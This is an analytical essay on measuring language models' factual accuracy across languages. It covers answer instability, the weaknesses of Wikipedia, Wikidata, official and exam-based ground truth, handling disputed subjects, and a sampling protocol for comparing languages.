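Suppose a model chooses among three years to answer a question and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the correct year scoring highest. It picks year *k* with a probability proportional to exp(a × z_k), where z_k is the year's score and *a* sets how strongly the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring year. If *a* is 2 in Hindi, the model gives the correct year 87% of the time. If *a* is 0.5 in Hebrew, it does so only 51% of the time. The gap is 36 points, even though the correct year scores highest in both languages.

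Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer would remove this gap. But if the model favoured a wrong year in Hebrew, it would only give that wrong answer more consistently. Piratla and colleagues call the first kind of error unbiased and the second biased.

Piratla and colleagues asked each question ten times and combined the answers. As the number of attempts grew, the answers in the source language and the other languages became more alike. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, and for 95% of the questions in a multiple-choice test that mixes several languages within each question.

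These figures are shares of all the questions, including those on which the languages never differed, so they don't show that instability causes 90% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 10.9 points more accurate in the source language than in the others, and biased errors on 10% of the questions could alone account for most of that difference. The ECLeKTic estimate also averages the answers from all 11 other languages, which could hide a consistent error in one of them.

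Questions whose answer is a year provide a cleaner test because a program can check the answers exactly. After ten attempts, the accuracy gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models. But only about 18% of ECLeKTic's questions, roughly 70, are of this kind, so the test could easily miss a moderate gap.

Piratla and colleagues also tried asking each question once, with translations into five other languages added to the prompt.

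| Model | Accuracy in the source language | Accuracy in other languages | Gap | Gap with five translations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 13.4 | 8.5 |

The gaps shrank for all five models, and several of the remaining gaps are within the margin of error. Piratla and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the translations may also have helped the models recall facts stored in another language. Experiments by Diskind and colleagues suggest that the choice of language matters in itself, since reasoning once in a well-chosen language helped more than reasoning once in the question's language.

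Instability and access failure may be much the same problem. A model that only weakly connects a Hebrew question to a fact it learned in Hindi would probably give varying answers in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues do not settle what causes the extra variation. Whatever the cause, unstable answers are still a model failure, because most people ask a question only once.

### What a fixed answer key can't rule out

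Translation can change a question even if the answer key stays the same. Piratla and colleagues found translation errors among the ECLeKTic questions for which answers still differed across languages after ten attempts. The Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival called it something closer to "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it had the original name. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that some translation models turned the title *Spectre* into a Hindi word for ghosts. These errors look like misunderstanding or access failure by the tested model, and they are probably more common in languages that translation systems handle badly.

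Goldman and colleagues had people check their translations and discarded questions that couldn't be translated. INCLUDE-2.0's English versions didn't get a full human check, so its comparisons between English and the original languages are less reliable.

The choice of questions can also favour one community, as the local questions in MultiLoKo showed. ECLeKTic reduces this problem by taking questions from all 12 languages, but seven of those use the Latin alphabet. When the model answers in Spanish, 165 of the 352 questions from other languages come from a language with the same alphabet, whereas none do when it answers in Hindi. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score into Hindi was only 59.6%, and it might have been higher if the test had included Marathi and Nepali, which share Hindi's script.

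INCLUDE-2.0's questions are parallel between each language and English, but not between, say, Bengali and Spanish, because each country's exams cover different subjects at different levels. Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare languages or countries. The high share of knowledge-dark questions in Ghana and Nigeria may therefore partly reflect harder exams.

An exam's answer key can also be one-sided. Some INCLUDE-2.0 questions concern disputed history, religion or politics, and only the exam authority's answer counts as correct. A model that gives a minority community's account loses the point, just as it would if the reference were a one-sided Wikipedia article.

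## How to build ground truth that serves every language equally

An exam key that accepts only one country's account of a war favours some languages over others. So does a Bengali Wikipedia page that omits a third of what is true about a novelist. These are different faults, and correcting one can leave the other in place. When evaluators call their ground truth (the answers they treat as correct) "language-neutral", they may mean any of four things:

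- shared key: every language gets the same questions with the same correct answers
- pooled evidence: the judge can use sources in any language
- equal error: the reference passes true claims at the same rate in every language, and false claims too
- even-handedness: the reference takes no side where communities disagree

### Three hard cases

Three examples show how these meanings differ. One is an invented mayor of a town near Barisal, who has a Bengali Wikipedia page but no English one. Another is Skardu, a town that Pakistan administers and India claims. The last is the Bengali word *abhiman*, the hurt a person feels when someone they love lets them down. English has no single word for it, and in Hindi the same word usually means pride.

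| | The mayor | Which country Skardu is in | What *abhiman* means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Works if someone writes the key from Bengali sources | Works if the key describes the dispute | Fails unless the question says which language the word is from |
| Pooled evidence | The Bengali page supplies the facts | Some sources support each answer | Hindi sources support the wrong meaning |
| Equal error | Needs sources on her as good as those on a Spanish mayor | Fails if the key adopts one side and the model's answer changes with the language | Needs a judge who accepts correct paraphrases equally often in each language |
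| Even-handedness | No effect unless her record is disputed | Needs both positions, each with its source | No effect, since nobody disputes either meaning |

Support scores can be compared directly across two languages only if coverage *c* and the false support rate *f* are the same in both. Any difference between the scores then comes from a difference in true precision. The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in precision, but the more accurate language still scores higher. If *c* or *f* differs, evaluators can correct the scores as long as they know both values for each language.

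Error rates can differ between languages even when every answer is checked against the same reference. Suppose evaluators check answers about the mayor's province against English Wikipedia, whatever language the model writes in. If the Bengali answers contain more details from the local press than the Spanish ones, more of the true claims in Bengali will be marked wrong. Pooling evidence raises coverage, but false claims may still pass at different rates, as happened when Vu and colleagues switched to web search.

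A one-sided answer key distorts the comparison between languages only when it causes more scoring errors in one language than in another. If the key lists "India" as the country for Skardu, a model that answers "Pakistan" in every language loses the same point in each, and the gap doesn't change. If the model answers "Pakistan" in Urdu and "India" in Hindi, only its Urdu score drops. A one-sided test can therefore still measure the gap correctly, though readers have other reasons to want both sides of a dispute.

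Equal error alone doesn't show that language caused the gap, because the questions may differ in difficulty. Evaluators also need parallel questions, which test the same facts in every language. *PolyFact* tests 2,500 facts in 12 languages this way, so a gap between two languages can't come from differences in the facts.

### Comparing the candidate sources

No existing source is complete, cheap and independent of Wikipedia all at once. The ratings below are rough.

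| Source | Coverage of local subjects | Independence from Wikipedia | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Weak | None | Very low | Omits local facts |
| Pooled language editions | Better | None | Low, plus translation | Contradictions and copied mistakes |
| Open web search | Good where local text is online | Partial, since many sites copy Wikipedia | Moderate | Lets false claims through, unevenly by language |
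| Wikidata | Many subjects, few facts on each | Partial | Very low | Missing statements |
| Government records | Good for public services and statistics | High | Moderate | Narrow subjects, official view only |
| Exams | Good for school and professional subjects | High | Moderate | Unequal difficulty, one-sided answers |
| Questions by native speakers | Good, but few questions | Depends on the writers' sources | High | Unequal difficulty |

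Pooling editions is technically easy. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) extends FActScore to Spanish and Danish by adding articles in those languages to the reference. It is harder to decide which edition to believe when two conflict. In the nine geography articles that Cappa and colleagues compared, the English versions averaged 94.6 references, the Italian 16.9 and the Dutch 4.9. Someone who settled a conflict by looking at the citations would usually find more in the English version, even where the Dutch editors were right.

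### How far Wikidata depends on Wikipedia

Wikidata looks like a natural source of ground truth. It stores each fact as a statement with an item, a property and a value, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. The same statement can serve every language, and evaluators can turn it into a question automatically.

Editors and bots copied part of Wikidata from Wikipedia. *Suggesting Citations for Wikidata Claims based on Wikipedia's External References* (Curotto and Hogan, 2020) reports that Wikidata held 1.124 billion statements in August 2020. About 69% cited an outside source, 6% cited Wikipedia and 25% cited nothing. If the outside citations are genuine, between 6% and 31% of the statements came from Wikipedia, depending on how many of the uncited statements came from there.

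*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) counted reference records instead of statements and found that about 5% recorded an import from Wikipedia or a sister project. But many statements can share one record. One record of imports from the Cebuano Wikipedia, which was written almost entirely by bots, supports more than 700,000 statements.

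Neither figure is very informative about biographies. Amaral and colleagues found that most of Wikidata's citations concern scientific publications and biology databases, so the averages mostly reflect those subjects. According to a 2015 opinion piece in The Signpost, references to Wikipedia and its sister projects were especially common for trivial statements, such as that an item is a human, and less common for population figures. That evidence is old, but referencing doesn't seem to have improved much since 2020. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found at least one reference on 72% of the 1.7 billion statements in a November 2025 copy of Wikidata.

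Evaluators can filter out Wikidata statements that are marked as imported from Wikipedia. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) measures how detailed Wikidata's entries are and doesn't count these imports as valid references. A benchmark could likewise keep only statements with a source outside Wikipedia, but this would shrink a database that already has large gaps.

Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined Wikidata's entries on 6.5 million people in August 2026. Only 38% listed a citizenship, and 64% had no birthplace. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the listed citizenships but 14% of the world's population. All the entries had a name in English, but only 18.2% had one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili, so a program checking a Swahili answer would often have to match names through English.

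Entries also differ in how detailed they are. Nwachukwu and colleagues sorted entries on oil paintings by level of detail, and 48% of the Brazilian paintings were in the lowest group, compared with none of the French ones. A question writer who needs three facts about each painting would therefore have to exclude far more of the Brazilian ones.

Wikidata also lacks the facts needed to check most of a long answer. It might include the invented novelist's birth year, but probably not that one of her novels is set in a river port. Shen and colleagues try to supply the missing text by matching each Wikidata statement to a sentence, table cell or summary box in 316 Wikipedia editions. When the subject had a page, their program found a match for 79% of facts in high-resource languages and 36% in low-resource ones.

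Some of that difference comes from the program. In a manual check, it had missed an estimated 17% of the facts it should have found in the best-resourced group of languages and 36% in the worst-resourced group. If those rates apply here, the pages contained about 95% and 56% of the facts, respectively. Even with a shared list of facts, evaluators therefore have unequal evidence across languages when they need text to support those facts.

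### Official records

Ground truth can come from government records instead of Wikipedia. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) took facts from South Africa's government services portal, which has the same pages in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared two versions of each page and kept only the facts that appeared in both. It then made altered copies with a wrong date, organisation, number or place. In one copy, the time limit for claiming unemployment benefit is two years instead of the correct six months.

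The tested models label 3,500 statements per language as correct or false, and half are false. Four open models scored about 9 to 16 points lower in the African languages than in English on F1, a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. When the models also received related facts from a database, the average gap fell from 12.6 points to 6.4. But that database is partly based on DBpedia, which takes its data from Wikipedia, so this version of the test isn't independent of Wikipedia.

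The answer key also contains mistakes, and more in some languages than in others. Two fluent speakers per language checked 500 pairs of statements. Both found an error or a mismatch in 6.2% of the isiZulu pairs and 9.6% of the Sepedi pairs. This difference could partly explain why models scored about four points lower in Sepedi than in isiZulu, although the key was meant to be identical in both.

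Multi-Hall-SA measures whether models notice planted errors, not how often they make things up. It also covers only public services, so it can't show what a model would say about a mayor or a novelist.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) uses official statistics to test recall. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin and translated them into English. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in all five languages. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

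| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 44% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 44% |

Asking about each country in each language separates two problems that a single Yorùbá score would mix. The models score much lower on Nigerian statistics in every language, and they also score lower in Yorùbá for every country. Afolabi and colleagues emphasise that scores fall by only 9 points in Yorùbá on Nigerian questions, compared with 22 to 24 points on questions about the other countries. However, the proportional drop is almost the same for all three countries.

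The 100 questions provide less information than 100 independent questions would, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report. A model that had learned that report well could answer most of the test. A larger English-only set on 54 African countries uses the same source for each indicator in every country, because sources disagree. This is an easy way to prevent differences in definition from looking like differences in knowledge.

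### Exams and questions by native speakers

Exams have answer keys written by people who know the subject. About 78% of the questions Romanou and colleagues collected are new rather than taken from existing benchmarks, so models are less likely to have memorised them. But exams from different countries were not designed to be equally hard.

Questions written by native speakers have the same weakness. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) brings together several sets that people wrote in the target language, including 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster and 1,614 from Estonian school exams. None has translation errors, but the sets differ markedly in how local their questions are, so a Norwegian score and an Estonian one measure different things.

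Native speakers wrote the 1,064 questions in *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11 languages. They used local encyclopedias, dictionaries, laws, academic papers, forums and folklore sites as well as Wikipedia. A reviewer then looked for one or two more independent sources for each answer. *MSQA* is therefore less dependent on Wikipedia than MultiLoKo, whose questions all come from popular Wikipedia pages.

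One of MSQA's quality checks could hide differences between languages, however. Three models answered each question five times, and people reviewed any question the models usually got right, sometimes revising or replacing it. If models answer questions about Spanish-speaking countries more accurately than questions about Thailand, this check removes more easy questions in Spanish than in Thai and brings the two scores closer together.

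Templates make it easier to produce parallel questions about many countries. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) describes questions made from English templates on subjects such as national parks and UNESCO sites, then machine-translated into other languages. Language experts checked 1,000 questions in each of six languages for grammar and clarity. A computed score for how well the translations preserved meaning was 0.94 for Spanish and German but 0.87 for Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, so translation quality may be uneven.

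The best compromise for comparing languages is probably to have native speakers of each language write questions from sources other than Wikipedia, and then pay people to translate every question into the other languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev had questions translated only into and out of English. Translating between every pair of languages would cost more, but it would let evaluators compare Bengali with Spanish on questions from both communities.

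### Answer keys for disputed subjects

Some apparent disputes, such as those over a city's population, disappear once the question defines its terms and gives a year. For real disputes, evaluators have three main options.

Evaluators can exclude questions that lack a single, unambiguous answer, as Chen and colleagues do. Exclusion suits a general accuracy score, but it can remove a much larger share of the questions in one language than in another. If evaluators drop 2% of the Spanish questions and 15% of the Urdu ones, they should publish those numbers, because the Urdu score no longer covers some subjects that Urdu speakers care about.

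An answer key can accept several attributed answers, each saying whose position it gives. Wikidata offers a model because, as Amaral and colleagues explain, it allows conflicting statements if each has a reference. If a question asks which country Skardu is in, the key could accept "Pakistan administers the town" and "India claims the town". It would reject "Skardu is in India" because that answer presents a claim as settled.

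This requires a rule about which positions to include. Having a reference isn't enough, since Curotto and Hogan cite an estimate that only 61% of Wikidata's references are both relevant and authoritative. Evaluators could require the formal position of a government or court, or support from several independent historians. The revisionist articles in the Croatian edition wouldn't qualify merely because a Wikipedia edition had published them.

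Accepting either position also lets a model give Urdu speakers only Pakistan's account and Hindi speakers only India's, and still get full marks in both languages. Using a separate exam key for each country has the same effect. Romanou and colleagues put disputed events in the same category as voting ages, because the accepted answer to both depends on the country. Country-specific answers work for voting ages if the question names the country, but for disputed events they reward a model for telling each side its own version.

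Finally, evaluators can score whether the model reports the dispute. For Skardu, they could give one point for saying that Pakistan administers the town and another for saying that India claims it. They should publish the two points separately, because a model that earns only the first in Urdu and only the second in Hindi would otherwise get the same score in both languages. The question has to allow more than a one-word answer. The test also needs some undisputed items, or a model could do well by describing everything as disputed.

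These measures capture different things, so combining them into one number would be confusing. It is simpler to exclude disputed items from the accuracy score and report separately how the model handles them.

### A protocol for comparing two languages

The following plan compares a model's long answers in Spanish and Bengali. It works for other pairs of languages too.

1. People from each community choose 100 local subjects, whether or not these have a Wikipedia page. Writers prepare a question on each, translators put it into the other language, and the model answers all 200 questions in both.
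2. A program splits the answers into atomic facts. The same judge checks each fact against the Wikipedia edition in the answer's language, then English Wikipedia, and then pooled evidence from all editions, official records and the web.
3. Evaluators draw three facts at random from each answer, or 600 per language. Two bilingual annotators with open web access label each one true, false or unresolved, without seeing the automatic verdicts. A third settles disagreements.
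4. The evaluators calculate coverage and the false support rate for each reference in each language.
5. They publish corrected scores with intervals, along with the number of true claims per answer, the abstentions and the unresolved claims.

Using the same bilingual annotators for both languages matters because a strict annotator then lowers both scores. Vu and colleagues used a different pair of native speakers for each language. The pairs' agreement scores were 79.8 in Spanish, 80.2 in Bengali and 73.1 in Arabic, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. High agreement within each pair doesn't show that the Spanish and Bengali annotators were equally strict.

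Here are invented results for the 600 facts in each language, checked against that language's Wikipedia edition.

| Annotators' label | Spanish, supported | Spanish, not supported | Bengali, supported | Bengali, not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 510 | 26 | 324 | 200 |
| False | 4 | 50 | 3 | 40 |
| Unresolved | 2 | 8 | 3 | 30 |

The support scores are 86% in Spanish and 55% in Bengali, a gap of 31 points. Coverage is 95% (510/536) in Spanish and 62% (324/524) in Bengali. The false support rate is about 7% in both.

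True precision in Spanish is between 89.3% (if every unresolved claim is false) and 91.0% (if every one is true). In Bengali it is between 87.3% and 92.8%. Before allowing for sampling error, the real gap could be anything from 3.7 points in favour of Spanish to 3.5 points in favour of Bengali, so almost all of the original 31-point gap came from the reference.

Because the sample is random, it gives true precision directly. The automatic verdicts on the thousands of remaining claims can make the estimate more exact:

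p = S·a + (1 − S)·b

Here S is the support score on all the claims, *a* is the share of supported claims that the annotators find true, and *b* is the share of unsupported claims that they find true. Evaluators should calculate p once with the unresolved claims counted as false and once with them counted as true. They can get an interval by resampling whole answers with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating p each time.

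This is safer than the correction based on c and f, which magnifies any error in coverage. That correction is useful when the annotated claims come from a different set of answers, but c and f should each have the same value in both sets.

### How many claims to check

The number of independent true claims needed to estimate coverage to within *d*, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² · c · (1 − c) / d²

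For a coverage of 0.60 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370. For a coverage of 0.95 it gives 73, so the language with the poorer reference needs five times as many true claims. If 90% of the model's claims are true, finding 370 true ones means checking about 410, plus extra to replace any that remain unresolved.

Measuring coverage to within five points isn't precise enough for the correction based on c and f, because a five-point error can move the result by about 8 points. Using the same 410 claims directly as a random sample gives an estimate of true precision that is accurate to within about 3 points.

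Claims from the same answer aren't independent. If the page on the novelist omits her whole teaching career, four true claims about it will all fail together. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·r

where *m* is the number of claims taken from each answer and *r* is the correlation between them. If r is 0.1, taking ten claims per answer raises the requirement from 370 true claims to about 700, while taking three raises it to about 440. It is therefore better to take a few claims from many answers. The 524 true Bengali claims in the example are worth about 437 independent ones. A pilot study would have to establish the real value of r.

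Published intervals don't always account for items being sampled in groups. Shen and colleagues checked 4,200 of their matches between facts and text, sampled in groups by page, and report that 92.1% were right, with an interval from 91.3% to 92.9%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is what 4,200 independent items would give. The sample also averages about 13 items for each of the 316 languages, which is enough for an overall figure but too few to compare languages.

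The false support rate is harder to estimate because accurate models make few false claims. In the Bengali example, 3 of 43 false claims passed, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Evaluators could plant errors like those in Multi-Hall-SA, but these may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes models make on their own.

### Numbers to publish beside the score

Answers in two languages can be equally precise but contain very different numbers of facts. In the larger set of biographies that Vu and colleagues collected, GPT-4 averaged 81.4 facts per person in Spanish and 46.4 in Bengali. If about 97% were true in both languages, the rate found in the internet check of the smaller set, a Spanish reader got about 79 true facts per person and a Bengali reader about 45.

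Abstentions can also change which model looks better. Chen and colleagues report them separately for MSQA.

| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers but also twice as many wrong ones. The same could happen between two languages if a model declines to answer more often in one of them, and a single accuracy figure would not show it.

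### Cost, missing sources and reliance on English

The protocol is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three annotators in Japan. At that rate, 600 claims cost $4,500 per language and model, or $135,000 for one model in 30 languages.

Evaluators can check fewer claims by sampling mostly unsupported ones, since supported claims are nearly always true. If 90% of the model's claims are true, and the false support rate is 0.05, and coverage is 0.60, then drawing about four fifths of the sample from the unsupported claims gives the same precision as a random sample with about 40% fewer claims. If coverage is 0.95, an even split needs about 80% fewer. Evaluators then have to weight the results to restore the original proportions of supported and unsupported claims. A short-answer test is cheaper still, because evaluators pay for the answer key once and can use it for every model.

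A second objection is that annotators will probably settle fewer claims in Bengali than in Spanish because, as Shah notes, both the available web evidence and the quality of search vary across languages. In the protocol, this widens the range for Bengali instead of lowering its score. That represents the uncertainty more accurately, but the range may be too wide to be useful. Newspaper archives, libraries and local experts can narrow it, at further cost.

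Evaluators can also measure how much the annotators miss. Amaral and colleagues gave online workers a short language test and then batches of six references, two of which had known answers. For Bengali, organisers could take true statements from printed local books, alter half of them and mix them with the model's claims. If annotators confirmed only 70% of the unaltered statements, the organisers would know that many unresolved claims are probably true. These checks don't help with the storyteller nobody has written about. Evaluators can interview people who know her, or say that the test doesn't cover people like her.

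Annotators may also rely on English sources because these are easier to find. An English source can show whether a Bengali claim is true, but annotators may leave claims unresolved when English sources don't cover them, or adopt the English account of a dispute. Recording the language of each deciding source would show how often annotators rely on English. A second group could check some of the claims using only Bengali sources, which would also show how many of them a person who reads only Bengali could confirm.

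Relying on translation may be less of a problem when annotators only read passages that have already been found. In the audit by Shen and colleagues, the program found the passages, and annotators consulted machine translation in 41% of cases, which changed the measured precision by at most 0.6 points. Searching in a language one reads poorly is harder, so the people who look for evidence should be fluent in the language of the claim.
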